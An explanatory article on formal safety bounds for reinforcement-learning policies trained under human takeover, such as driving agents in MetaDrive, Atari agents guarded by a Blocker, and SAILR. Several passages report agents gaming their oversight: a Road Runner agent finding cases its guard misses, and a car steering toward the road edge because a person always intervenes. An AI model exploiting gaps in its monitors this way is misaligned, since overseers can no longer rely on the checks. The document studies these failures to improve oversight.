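# Formal safety guarantees for reinforcement-learning policies trained from human intent signals

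## What is a safety guarantee, and what are human intent signals?

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes it more likely to choose the actions that earned more. An engineer usually writes the formula for the reward, but for many tasks nobody can write a good one. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, give the example of driving, where no hand-written formula produces everything a good driver does, including overtaking, yielding, making emergency stops and negotiating with other vehicles. The policy can instead be trained from human intent signals, which are people's demonstrations, corrections, decisions to stop the policy, and preferences.

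A formal safety guarantee is a theorem about a policy. It has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this measure of failure is at most this number". The theorem covers every situation its assumptions allow, whereas a crash-free test drive is evidence of safety but covers only the situations that came up. When a policy is trained from human intent signals, some of the assumptions are about the person giving them, such as how often that person makes a mistake or fails to notice one made by the policy.

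### A car, a simulator and a supervisor

The running example is an experiment by Li and colleagues. A person sits with both hands on a steering wheel and watches a car drive itself through MetaDrive, a simulator that places traffic, cones and warning triangles on generated roads. When there is danger, the person presses a paddle and takes over the driving. The learner gets no reward. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, used the same setup with keyboards, gamepads and wheels in several simulators.

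The mathematical model is a Markov decision process. At each step t, the car is in a state s (its speed, its heading, the distances to everything around it) and takes an action a (steering, throttle, brake). The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. An episode lasts at most T steps, the horizon. Li and colleagues set T = 1,000, which is about 100 seconds of driving in their experiment. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later events, so an event t steps ahead has weight γ^t. With their γ of 0.99, an event 69 steps ahead has about half the weight of an immediate one.

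Failure is represented by a hidden cost C(s, a), which the learner never sees. It is 1 if taking action a in state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. C defines what a theorem bounds, and whoever states the theorem chooses what counts as a failure. Li and colleagues set C to 1 when the action leads to an unsafe state, while Peng and colleagues do so when it violates the person's intention. The discounted failure count is the expected sum of γ^t · C over an episode.

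A policy also determines which states come up, since a car that hugs the kerb meets a lot of kerb. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, write this down as the visitation distribution:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(state s and action a at step t)

The distribution d is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state and action. Averaging C over d and dividing by 1 − γ gives the discounted failure count. A failure rate is therefore always measured over the states that a particular policy visits, even when the statement of the theorem omits this.

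### What each signal reveals and leaves out

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed interpreting all these inputs as choices from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick options with a higher reward. The probability of picking option c is proportional to exp(β · r(c)), where r is the reward the person has in mind and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. What the learner can infer therefore depends on the options the person passed over, which the learner often has to guess.

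A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. The person chose that way of doing it over all the others, so a single recording carries a lot of information about what they want. In Jeon and colleagues' toy example, a robot crosses a room containing a rug. One demonstrated path around the rug rules out every reward under which walking on the rug is good, dirtying it is good, or the goal is bad. Demonstrations don't show how to recover from situations that a competent demonstrator never gets into, and they pass on the demonstrator's faults. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that methods generally assume a demonstration is optimal for the person's internal reward, but the human driving that Li and colleagues recorded averaged 0.16 safety violations per episode.

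When a supervisor takes over the car, the learner gets evidence that the car's action was unacceptable and an example of a replacement. It doesn't observe what would have happened without the takeover, such as whether the car would have missed the cone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates corrections made afterwards, where the original behaviour is on record, from interventions made during the action, where the learner can only estimate what would have happened. Learners also draw inferences from the absence of a takeover. Peng and colleagues treat it as a sign that the action matched the person's preferences, which is only true if the person was paying attention.

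A stop ends the behaviour without supplying an alternative. Pronovost and colleagues demonstrate this problem using a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether, so it avoided every stop but never completed the task.

A safe-or-unsafe label marks one action in one state as acceptable or unacceptable. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an Atari-playing agent for about four and a half hours and block its catastrophic moves, then trained a classifier on the resulting labels to take over the blocking. Such labels don't show how unsafe an action is (scraping a cone and hitting a pedestrian are both "unsafe") or rank the safe actions. Looser thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are even harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues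 cite evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so a thumbs-down may mean only that the behavior was worse than the person had hoped.

A pairwise preference records which of two behaviours a person likes better. If two robot paths both end at the goal, comparing them gives no information about the goal. Preferences are also only relative, so the better of two drives may still end in a crash. Turning many such choices into a score requires a statistical model of the person, which adds its own assumptions.

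*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each type of feedback narrows the set of possible rewards in a small grid world, assuming a perfectly consistent teacher. With five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest set, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest set, because a person can compare any two behaviours, while a stop only concerns the one in progress. Stops came last in both cases. But in a test world with lava, stops did better than randomly chosen comparisons, because people stop the agent at the lava's edge, while two random paths rarely differ in whether they touch lava. This is a point in favour of stops for safety work.

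### Why the bounded quantity matters

Li and colleagues counted about 30 safety violations over the 30,000 steps of supervised training, or 0.001 per step. Suppose every step fails with that probability. Here is the same car, measured four ways:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of failure at a given step | 0.001 |
| Discounted failure count, γ = 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 steps | 1 |
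| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent steps | 63% |

The discounted count is 0.001 / (1 − 0.99), and the 63% is 1 − 0.999^1000. They differ so much because they cover drives of different lengths. Discounting can be read as ending the drive at random. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that discounted and fixed-horizon costs match when the horizon is drawn from a geometric distribution. At γ = 0.99, the drive has a 1% chance of ending after each step, so it lasts about 100 steps on average, a tenth of the 1,000 steps used for the 63%.

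The 63% figure also assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which they are not in real driving. Without independence, the same failure rate at every step means the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.1%, if one drive in a thousand fails at every step, to 100%, if every drive fails exactly once, at a random step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives an inequality that doesn't need independence: the chance of any failure is at most the expected undiscounted number of failures. That number is 1 in this example, so the inequality gives an upper bound of 100%, which is vacuous, meaning true but unable to rule anything out.

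Starting from a discounted count is much worse. A failure at the end of the episode is weighted by only about γ^T, so the conversion has to multiply by γ^(−T). *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this step in a proof. For γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the factor is about 23,000. A car that always crashes on the last step and never earlier has a discounted failure count of roughly 0.00004. To show by this route that the chance of a crash is below 5%, someone would have to prove that the discounted count is below about 0.000002.

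### Comparing two policies, and distribution shift

Many bounds start from how closely the learned policy matches another policy, often the person's. One measure of this is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Another is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q, which is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio of p's probability to q's.

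Suppose a pedestrian is ahead and the only actions are "brake" and "continue". The person brakes with probability 0.99 and the car with probability 0.90. The total variation distance is 0.09. The KL divergence is 0.071 with the person as p and 0.144 with the car as p, so the order matters. These numbers are fairly small, but the car fails to brake ten times as often as the person. KL divergence can also be infinite, if q gives zero probability to something that happens under p, while total variation never exceeds 1.

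Either measure compares the policies in one state. Comparing them over a whole drive requires an average over states, which raises the problem of distribution shift, where the situations in the training data differ from the ones the policy meets when it acts. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human actions, keeps errors low in the states the human visited, but the car then has to drive through the states its own actions lead to. A small error takes it to a state the person rarely visited, where the policy is less accurate and the next error is bigger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this loop as compounding errors. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is running.

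Li and colleagues cloned a policy from 36,000 steps of human driving in which 98% of episodes reached the destination, but the clone reached it in only 1% of test episodes. The test roads were new to the clone, so its own compounding errors may not explain the whole drop. The training data can also be skewed from the start. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo and Lee, 2026) studies recordings that are incomplete or come from a biased set of states.

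The classic remedy, DAgger, asks the expert for the right action in states that the learner itself reaches (*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, 2010). Its test problems included steering a car in a 3D racing game. Takeovers help in a similar way because they provide human actions where the car gets into trouble.

### Three gaps between a signal and a safe car

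The gap between signal and intention comes from ambiguity, which more data doesn't always resolve. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited, error-free feedback from one environment can fail to rule out a wrong reward if another environment involves trade-offs that never arise in the first. For example, a supervisor who only sees roads without cyclists can take over the driving a million times without showing how much room to leave a cyclist.

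A learner that reads a person's intentions perfectly can still act unsafely, because people sometimes want unsafe things, like driving too close to the car in front, and they fail to object to harms they don't notice. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one the overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances. This definition separates hitting pedestrians from driving slowly, but it also defines harm by the overseer's judgement. A theorem about violated intentions therefore applies to collisions only under a further assumption that links the two.

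There can also be a wide gap between the supervised policy, in which the car and a person share control during training, and the unaided policy, which drives alone. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for triggering takeovers, the car learned to head straight for the edge of the road, because the person would always step in. Alone, it completed none of its test drives. With their full method, the unaided car had an 83% success rate but still averaged 0.79 violations per test episode, compared with 0.16 for the human drivers.

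That 0.79 and the 30 violations in all of training are in different units, so comparing them directly doesn't show that the car got worse when the person left. Training ran for at least 30 episodes, so it averaged at most one violation per episode, over a period when the car was still learning the basics. A bound on the supervised policy doesn't imply that the unaided policy is safe or unsafe without some argument to connect them.

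### Questions to put to any guarantee

- Which policy does it cover? Apart from the split between supervised and unaided policies, training produces a long series of versions. Peng and colleagues report test results for the best one, which need not be the last.
- Which quantity does it bound? Wachi and colleagues list seven common ways to state a safety constraint, from a cap on the expected discounted cost to a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1.
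- On which states? Li and colleagues assume that the person's error rates are small in every state, which is a lot to ask. Peng and colleagues only assume it on average. As printed, though, their average runs over the states the human's own policy visits, while their proof uses the states of the supervised policy. The wording of the assumption ("during human-AI shared control") suggests that they meant the latter.
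- With what probability? A guarantee about the chance of a crash may itself hold only with some probability over the training run. Mestres and colleagues prove that their safety bound holds throughout K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the allowed chance of a bad estimate at each update. With δ = 0.001 and 1,000 updates, that floor is zero. A smaller δ fixes this fairly cheaply, as the number of trial runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.
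- What does it assume about the human? Takeover bounds typically need a human error rate ε, the chance per step that the person's own action is bad, and a missed-takeover rate κ, the chance per step that the car's action is bad and the person lets it through. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a supervisor who is attentive for the whole of training. They recruited five college students, kept each session under an hour and gave them at least three hours of rest afterwards, which is a good deal kinder than most supervision jobs.

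## How safe is training while a person can take over?

An agent that learns only from its own experience has to cause a catastrophe, or something like it, before it can learn to avoid one. Saunders and colleagues therefore had a person block their agent's catastrophic moves. They proved no bound, but later theorems describe much the same arrangement, and their experiment shows how it can go wrong.

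### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

The researchers slowed down three Atari games so that the person could check every frame, and they penalized the agent for each blocked action. A classifier called the Blocker later took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers treated certain outcomes as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. They picked only outcomes that a guard can prevent at the last moment. Driving is harder to guard because some crashes become unavoidable well before they happen.

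The agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without a guard, but none in Pong or Space Invaders with one. In Road Runner, the guard reduced the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which would still mean 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker did much worse. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat the first level, where it scores more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably had not been trained on similar examples, and the death rate rose almost to the unguarded level. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. A guard's miss rate early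 in training can therefore be a poor guide to its later miss rate, because a learning agent tends to find the cases the guard misses.

The researchers also trained an agent with penalties but no blocking, and it kept causing catastrophes in every game. In Pong, they traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The guard therefore had to stay in place even after the agent seemed to have learned.

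Training a Blocker takes human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

human time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

For Pong, the watching time was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from an agent this careful from the start would take 110 days of uninterrupted watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge they could fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

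Researchers are still trying to automate human takeover. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a module that overrides a robot's policy and chooses the recovery action when the robot stops making progress. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps human takeover as a safety backstop.

### A bound that counts failures step by step

The simplest theorem about takeovers comes from Peng and colleagues. Their learning method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), assigns a value of +1 to the person's action during a takeover and −1 to the action it replaced, then spreads these values to other states. The theorem relies only on a description of who is in control at each step, so it doesn't depend on how PVP assigns or spreads values.

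In state s the agent proposes an action μ(s). Let I(s) be 1 if the person takes over and 0 if not, and let h(s) be the chance that the person's own action in that state is unwanted. As before, C is 1 for an unwanted action and 0 otherwise. The chance that the supervised policy does something unwanted in state s is

(1 − I(s)) · C(s, μ(s)) + I(s) · h(s)

The first term is 1 when the agent errs and the person lets it through. The second covers the person's own mistakes while driving.

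Now average both terms over the states that the supervised policy visits. The first average is the missed-takeover rate, which is at most κ. The average of I(s) is the takeover rate ψ, so if the person errs on at most a fraction ε of the steps they drive, the second average is at most εψ. An unwanted action therefore has a chance of at most κ + εψ per step. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives

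discounted failure count ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

If κ, ε and ψ are the exact rates, the two sides of the bound are equal. For the same reason, the bound predicts very little, since anyone using it must already know how often the person misses an error. It also does not depend on the learning method, and holds even for an agent that acts at random, provided the person catches enough of its mistakes.

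The derivation works only if the three rates refer to the steps of the supervised policy. As already noted, the printed assumptions average over the human driver's own states instead, and this mismatch can matter a lot. Suppose a human driver spends 0.1% of steps on the hard shoulder and the supervised car spends 10% there. The agent errs on every step there, the person never reacts, and nothing else goes wrong. Averaged over the human driver's states, κ is 0.001, so the bound at γ = 0.99 is 0.1, while the true discounted count is 10.

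Changing the states in the assumptions fixes κ but not ε. People take over at the hardest moments, when they are most likely to make mistakes. If the person drives 10% of the steps and errs on 1% of those, but would never err elsewhere, their average error rate over all states is 0.001. The formula then adds only 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per step for human mistakes, a tenth of the true figure. Measuring ε only on the steps the person drives would correct this. So would dropping ψ and using (κ + ε)/(1 − γ), which holds either way, because the mistakes made during takeovers are only some of those the person would make if they drove every step.

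The rates must also use the same discounting as the failure count. A car that errs only on the first of 1,000 steps has an undiscounted error rate of 0.001. That rate would suggest a bound of 0.1 on the discounted failure count, but that count is 1.

### How much depends on missed takeovers

The missed-takeover rate, κ, is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the person misses. If the agent errs on 20% of steps early in training and the person misses 5% of those errors, κ is 0.01. The table shows this case and three others, all with γ = 0.99, a human error rate of 0.001 and a person who takes over whenever they notice an error.

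| Agent errs on | Person misses | κ | Bound on discounted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of steps | 5% of errors | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 20% of steps | 20% of errors | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| 2% of steps | 5% of errors | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 2% of steps | 50% of errors | 0.01 | 1.0 |

A discounted count of 1 corresponds to about one unwanted action in every 100 steps, or every ten seconds of driving in the MetaDrive experiments. That count puts no useful limit on the chance of at least one unwanted action. In the last row, the agent errs a tenth as often, but the person watching it misses ten times as large a share of its errors, so there is no safety benefit.

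Peng and colleagues report crashes and takeover rates but not missed takeovers, which can be roughly estimated if crashes stand in for unwanted actions. With PVP and a keyboard, the supervised car crashed about 77 times in 40,000 steps, or 0.0019 per step, and the person drove 37% of the time. A person driving alone crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 0.0013 per step. If people crash at the same rate during takeovers as when driving alone, their driving would explain about 0.0005 of the 0.0019. That would leave 0.0014, or three-quarters of the crashes, for missed takeovers. The true share is probably lower, because people take over in dangerous situations.

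### The longer proof for HACO

Li and colleagues had published a more complicated bound the year before, for Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO). HACO learns a score for each action. When a person takes over, training raises the score of the person's action and lowers the score of the agent's. The agent learns to choose actions with high scores, to keep its choices varied and to avoid takeovers. The penalty for causing a takeover applies only at the takeover's first step. It depends on the angle between the two actions, treated as vectors of steering and acceleration, so the penalty is small when the agent's action points in nearly the same direction as the person's.

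The theorem assumes that in every state the person's action is unsafe with probability at most ε, and that κ limits the unsafe actions the person would let through. It also uses a quantity K′, the "human expert tolerance". This is the area of the set of actions that the person would allow, in the state where that area is largest. If steering and acceleration each run from −1 to 1, a person who allowed everything would have K′ = 4. Writing V_b for the discounted failure count of the supervised policy, the printed bound is

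V_b ≤ [ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

The proof compares the supervised policy with the person driving alone. Let V_h(s) be the discounted failure count if the person drives from state s onwards. The "advantage" of an action a, which here means extra failures, is

A(s, a) = C(s, a) + γV_h(s′) − V_h(s)

where s′ is the next state. It is the change in expected failures if the car takes action a now and the person drives from then on, compared with the person driving from s.

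Add up these advantages along a supervised drive, giving step t the weight γ^t. Most of the V_h terms cancel, because each step adds a term that the following step subtracts. What remains is the discounted failure count of the drive minus V_h at the starting state. Taking averages gives the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002:

V_b = V_h + (average advantage over the supervised policy's steps) / (1 − γ)

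When the person takes over, the average advantage is zero, because the person's driving is the standard of comparison. Only the steps on which the agent keeps control matter. Li and colleagues bound the three parts of the advantage separately on those steps. The C part is at most κ. A person who errs with probability at most ε per step has a V_h of at most ε/(1 − γ), so they bound the γV_h(s′) part by γεK′/(1 − γ). They drop the last part, −V_h(s), because it is never positive. Substituting all this into the lemma gives

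V_b ≤ [ε + κ + γεK′/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

This expression contains ε where the paper prints ε². No step in the proof produces the square, so it is probably a slip. With ε = κ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and K′ = 4, the printed version gives about 0.24 and the version with ε gives about 39.8. The maximum possible is 100, for a car that fails at every step. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the same argument for a guard that is itself a trained driving policy, and its last line has ε, not ε².

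Both proofs have a more serious fault. For continuous actions such as steering, a policy has a probability density, which can exceed 1, but the proofs replace the agent's density with 1 as if that were its maximum. Li and colleagues also describe κ as a probability but define it as the area of the unsafe actions the person would allow.

Suppose that in every state these actions fill a square with sides of 0.1, so that κ = 0.01. An agent that spreads its choices evenly over the full area of 4 picks one of them with probability 0.0025, while an agent that has settled on an action inside the square picks one every time. If the person's driving is faultless, the theorem's upper bound on the discounted failure count is 1, but the second agent's actual count is 100. HACO encourages varied choices, which discourages such sharply peaked policies but doesn't rule them out. PVP's agents always choose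 the same action in a given state, so the step could never apply to them.

The repair is to define κ as the probability that the agent takes an unsafe action and the person allows it. The area K′ then disappears, because the agent's probabilities over the allowed actions add up to at most 1. Here are the four versions with the same numbers, using the 28% takeover rate from HACO's experiment for the direct count:

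| Version | Bound on discounted count |
|---|---|
| HACO, as printed | 0.24 |
| HACO, with ε substituted correctly | 39.8 |
| HACO, also using probabilities instead of areas | 10.1 |
| PVP's direct count | 0.13 |

The repaired bound is still about 80 times as large as the direct count because it drops the −V_h(s) term. V_h usually changes little from one step to the next, so this term would nearly cancel γV_h(s′). Without it, the bound adds all of the person's expected future failures again at every step the agent drives. The direct count avoids this because it depends only on who acts at the current step and whether the action is bad.

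If κ is a probability, HACO's printed inequality is also true, because the direct count shows that V_b is at most (κ + ε)/(1 − γ), which is smaller than the printed bound. However, HACO's proof doesn't establish the inequality, and the term with K′ is unnecessary.

The same faults appear in *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), which extends HACO with a penalty for disrupting the traffic behind the car. Its appendix restates the theorem with the density step and the ε² unchanged. Both papers also cite the assumption about the person's actions where the proof needs the one about missed takeovers. *HAIM-DRL* therefore adds no independent support for the bound.

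The loose proof also affects a comparison between takeover rules. Under the 2021 rule, the guard steps in when it would be unlikely to choose the agent's action. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) proposed stepping in only when the agent's action would lower expected future reward by more than a set amount. They argue that their rule is safer in theory because its bound grows with 1/(1 − γ), while the 2021 bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)². But if one grants the density step in the 2021 proof, a direct count removes the squared term from that bound too, so the new rule's apparent advantage is a result of how the older bound was proved.

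Their own bound has a different weakness, which is that it allows the supervised policy more failures than the guard if the policy also earns more reward. If one failure counts as much as one unit of reward, five extra units of reward permit five extra failures. The rule also requires a reward and an estimate of its future total, which a person pressing a paddle doesn't supply.

Some other driving papers bound performance instead of failures. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses the takeover rate to bound how far the supervised policy's states can differ from the agent's, and *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) gives a lower bound on a mixed policy's performance.

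### Training safety in the experiments

Li and colleagues report about 30 safety violations in 30,000 steps of HACO training, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 11. Each violation was a collision with a vehicle or an obstacle. Each run took about 50 minutes. One person supervised each run and drove an average of 8,316 of the steps.

For comparison, they also trained agents by ordinary reinforcement learning with a written reward. The agent with the success rate closest to HACO's on test roads (82% against 83%) used the soft actor-critic algorithm with a penalty for collisions. It had about 2,768 violations during training, 92 times as many as HACO, but it also trained for many more steps (a million), so it had less than three times as many violations per step.

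The totals measure the harm done in producing a policy of a given quality, and by that measure HACO does far better. The rates per step are closer to what the theorems bound, but they probably make the baseline look safer than it should, because most of its million steps came after the stage of training that HACO's 30,000 steps cover.

The same simulator appears in the other two studies, which allows a rough comparison:

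| Training run | Steps | Violations | Per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, human guard, one map (Peng and colleagues, 2021) | 15,000 | 6 | 0.4 |
| HACO, steering wheel (Li and colleagues) | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Person driving alone, keyboard (Peng and colleagues) | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 |
| PVP, keyboard (Peng and colleagues) | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 |
| Soft actor-critic, no person (Li and colleagues) | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 |
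| HACO, keyboard (Peng and colleagues) | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 |

HACO's violation rate was more than three times as high in the second study as in the first, even though the person drove 48% of the steps instead of 28%. The second study's run had more violations per step than the baseline with no supervisor. It was a single run with a different input device, so it is weak evidence about HACO itself. But it suggests that ε and κ vary a lot with the person and the controls, and that a value measured in one laboratory may not hold in another.

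Li and colleagues also tested two simpler methods that copy the person's actions, HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression. In one run each, they had 38 and 77 violations, compared with HACO's 30. Both started from 30,000 steps of recorded human driving, so their cars skipped the clumsiest stage of learning. The HG-DAgger car was nearly as safe as HACO's under supervision, but it reached its destination in only 4% of tests when it drove on its own.

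## Does the bound still hold when the person leaves?

The takeover bounds cover only the supervised policy. Suppose a car steers off the road at every opportunity and a faultless supervisor corrects it every time. The missed-takeover rate and the human error rate are both zero, so the bound on the discounted failure count is also zero. Without the supervisor, the same car crashes on every drive. A guarantee for the unaided policy therefore also requires some measure of the car's own behavior, such as how often it triggers takeovers or how closely its actions match the person's.

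### Counting drives with a takeover

Suppose that a failure ends the drive. Run the same policy twice on the same road with the same chance events, once with a supervisor and once without. The two drives are identical until the first takeover. If the unaided drive fails, then either the supervised drive failed in the same way or the supervisor had already taken over. It follows that

P(unaided failure) ≤ P(supervised failure) + P(at least one takeover)

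*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves this inequality for drives of any length. The supervisor in the paper is a program with a backup policy, but the argument also works for a person. It requires takeover data from the final version of the policy, because takeovers of earlier versions are evidence about different policies.

The same reasoning gives an exact formula:

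P(unaided failure) = P(failure before any takeover) + q · P(at least one takeover)

For a drive where the supervisor took over, q is the chance that the car would have failed without the takeover. The supervisor's own driving mistakes drop out of the calculation. The inequality is equivalent to setting q to 1, as if every takeover had prevented a crash, so a supervisor who takes over too readily weakens the bound without making the car any worse. We can't determine q from a training log because the log doesn't record how each drive would have ended without the takeover.

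How much a 1% takeover rate matters depends on how the takeovers are spread. If a new takeover starts on 1% of steps, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a 1,000-step trip is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%, and the bound is vacuous. If the person instead drives one trip in a hundred from start to finish and none of the others, the takeover rate is still 1%, but the chance of a takeover on a given trip is only 1%. For independent takeovers to be that rare, they would have to start about once every 100,000 steps, or once every 2.8 hours at ten steps per second.

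### Training a car to avoid takeovers

Wagener and colleagues make takeovers rare by penalizing them during training. Their algorithm, SAILR, estimates how much the agent's proposed action would raise the probability of failure compared with letting the backup policy act. When the increase exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over. The learner treats the takeover as the end of the episode and receives a penalty of size p.

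Let g be the gap between the learned policy's expected total reward in this modified task and the best possible total. Suppose also that every blocked action has a permitted alternative in the same state. The policy could then swap its blocked actions for permitted ones, which would avoid every penalty and lose no reward. The gap g must therefore be at least p times the chance of a takeover, which gives

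P(unaided failure) ≤ P(supervised failure) + g/p

with both probabilities discounted. If p is 1, γ is 0.99 and each step earns between 0 and 1, the total reward can reach 100. Limiting the extra risk to 1% then takes a policy within 0.01 of the best total. That is hard to check, because the best total is usually unknown.

The supervised part of the guarantee is also weak at the settings used in the experiments. Its bound is the backup policy's estimated failure probability, plus the takeover threshold divided by 1 − γ, plus an allowance for errors in the estimate. Wagener and colleagues used thresholds of 0.08 for one version of a simulated point robot and 0.2 for the simulated half-cheetah runner. With their γ of 0.99, the threshold terms alone are 8 and 20, so the bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A tighter bound within the proof gives 89% and 95%, even assuming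 a perfect backup policy.

The condition about permitted alternatives matters in practice. The half-cheetah had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. With a guard that checked only the predicted height after the next step, the robot committed no violations in training, but it was consistently unsafe once the guard was removed. The researchers think this guard probably intervened when the robot had no permitted action left. Policies trained with another guard, which planned 16 steps ahead, stayed safe without it.

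A small example in the paper's appendix shows how this happens. An agent can earn a reward of 1 by moving to a state where the guard blocks every action. If the penalty is small enough, the best policy collects the reward and incurs the penalty. Without the guard, that policy fails every time. A larger penalty doesn't always help, because discounting shrinks penalties that come later. At γ = 0.99, an immediate reward of 1 outweighs a penalty of 100 that comes 460 steps later. The same problem arises when a human driver takes over only once the car is already skidding.

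Penalties can also fall on the wrong actions when people take over late. Li and colleagues tried replacing HACO's angle-based penalty with a fixed penalty for each takeover, and the car learned to stay at its starting point, where it rarely needed a takeover. They explain that a late takeover can penalize a correct action, so the car can't learn which actions caused the problem.

### Copying the person closely enough

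Imitation provides another link between the person and the unaided car. Let the person drive while the learned policy, which has no control, also picks an action at every step. Call the chance per step that the two actions differ the disagreement rate, ε′, averaged over the person's own drives. Adding up the steps, the chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is at most Tε′. On a drive with no disagreement, the learned policy would have produced exactly the same drive. Therefore

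P(policy's catastrophe) ≤ P(person's catastrophe) + Tε′

The bound counts a drive as lost from the first disagreement onwards, so it still holds however badly the policy behaves in unfamiliar states after that. It covers the unaided policy and doesn't assume that the person is safe. If the person crashes on 10% of drives, a policy with no disagreements will crash on 10% too.

If a policy agrees with the person on 99% of steps, the bound adds 10 to a probability over 1,000 steps, which makes it uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping the extra risk to 1% requires ε′ = 0.00001, or one disagreement in 100 drives. About 300 fresh drives without any disagreement would support the 1% figure with 95% confidence, and they would take a little over eight hours. Training a policy that could pass this test is harder. The bound also counts harmless disagreements, such as braking a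 tenth of a second early, as if they were crashes.

### When failures add up

The factor of T applies to a catastrophe, which can happen only once. If each step can add a failure, a drive that goes wrong can contribute up to T failures. The chance of a disagreement is still at most Tε′, so the expected number of extra failures is at most T × Tε′ = T²ε′. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved this bound in 2010, and no general bound can improve on it. For example, a car might start on the wrong side of the road in one drive out of 100 and stay there for all 1,000 steps. On the person's drives, the policy disagrees only at the first step, so its average disagreement rate is 0.00001. The car still averages 10 failures per drive, which is exactly T²ε′.

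DAgger reduces this growth. Its first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations. In each later round, the current policy runs, the expert labels every state the policy visits with the right action, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. At the end, the experimenter keeps the policy that does best in validation.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* shows what this gains. Let J(t) be the expected total cost if the learned policy drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Then J(0) is the expert's cost and J(T) is the learned policy's. Going from J(t − 1) to J(t) changes who chooses one action. If the two would choose the same action, the cost stays the same. If not, suppose it rises by at most u. Adding up all T changes gives

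policy's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

where ε, in this formula only, is the disagreement rate on the learned policy's own states.

The number u measures how much damage one wrong action can do if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is. If one mistake can ruin the whole drive, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for behavioural cloning. The table uses a disagreement rate of 0.00001 throughout and takes u = 5 for DAgger.

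| Steps in a drive | Extra chance of a catastrophe, cloning | Extra failures, cloning | Extra failures, DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.5 |

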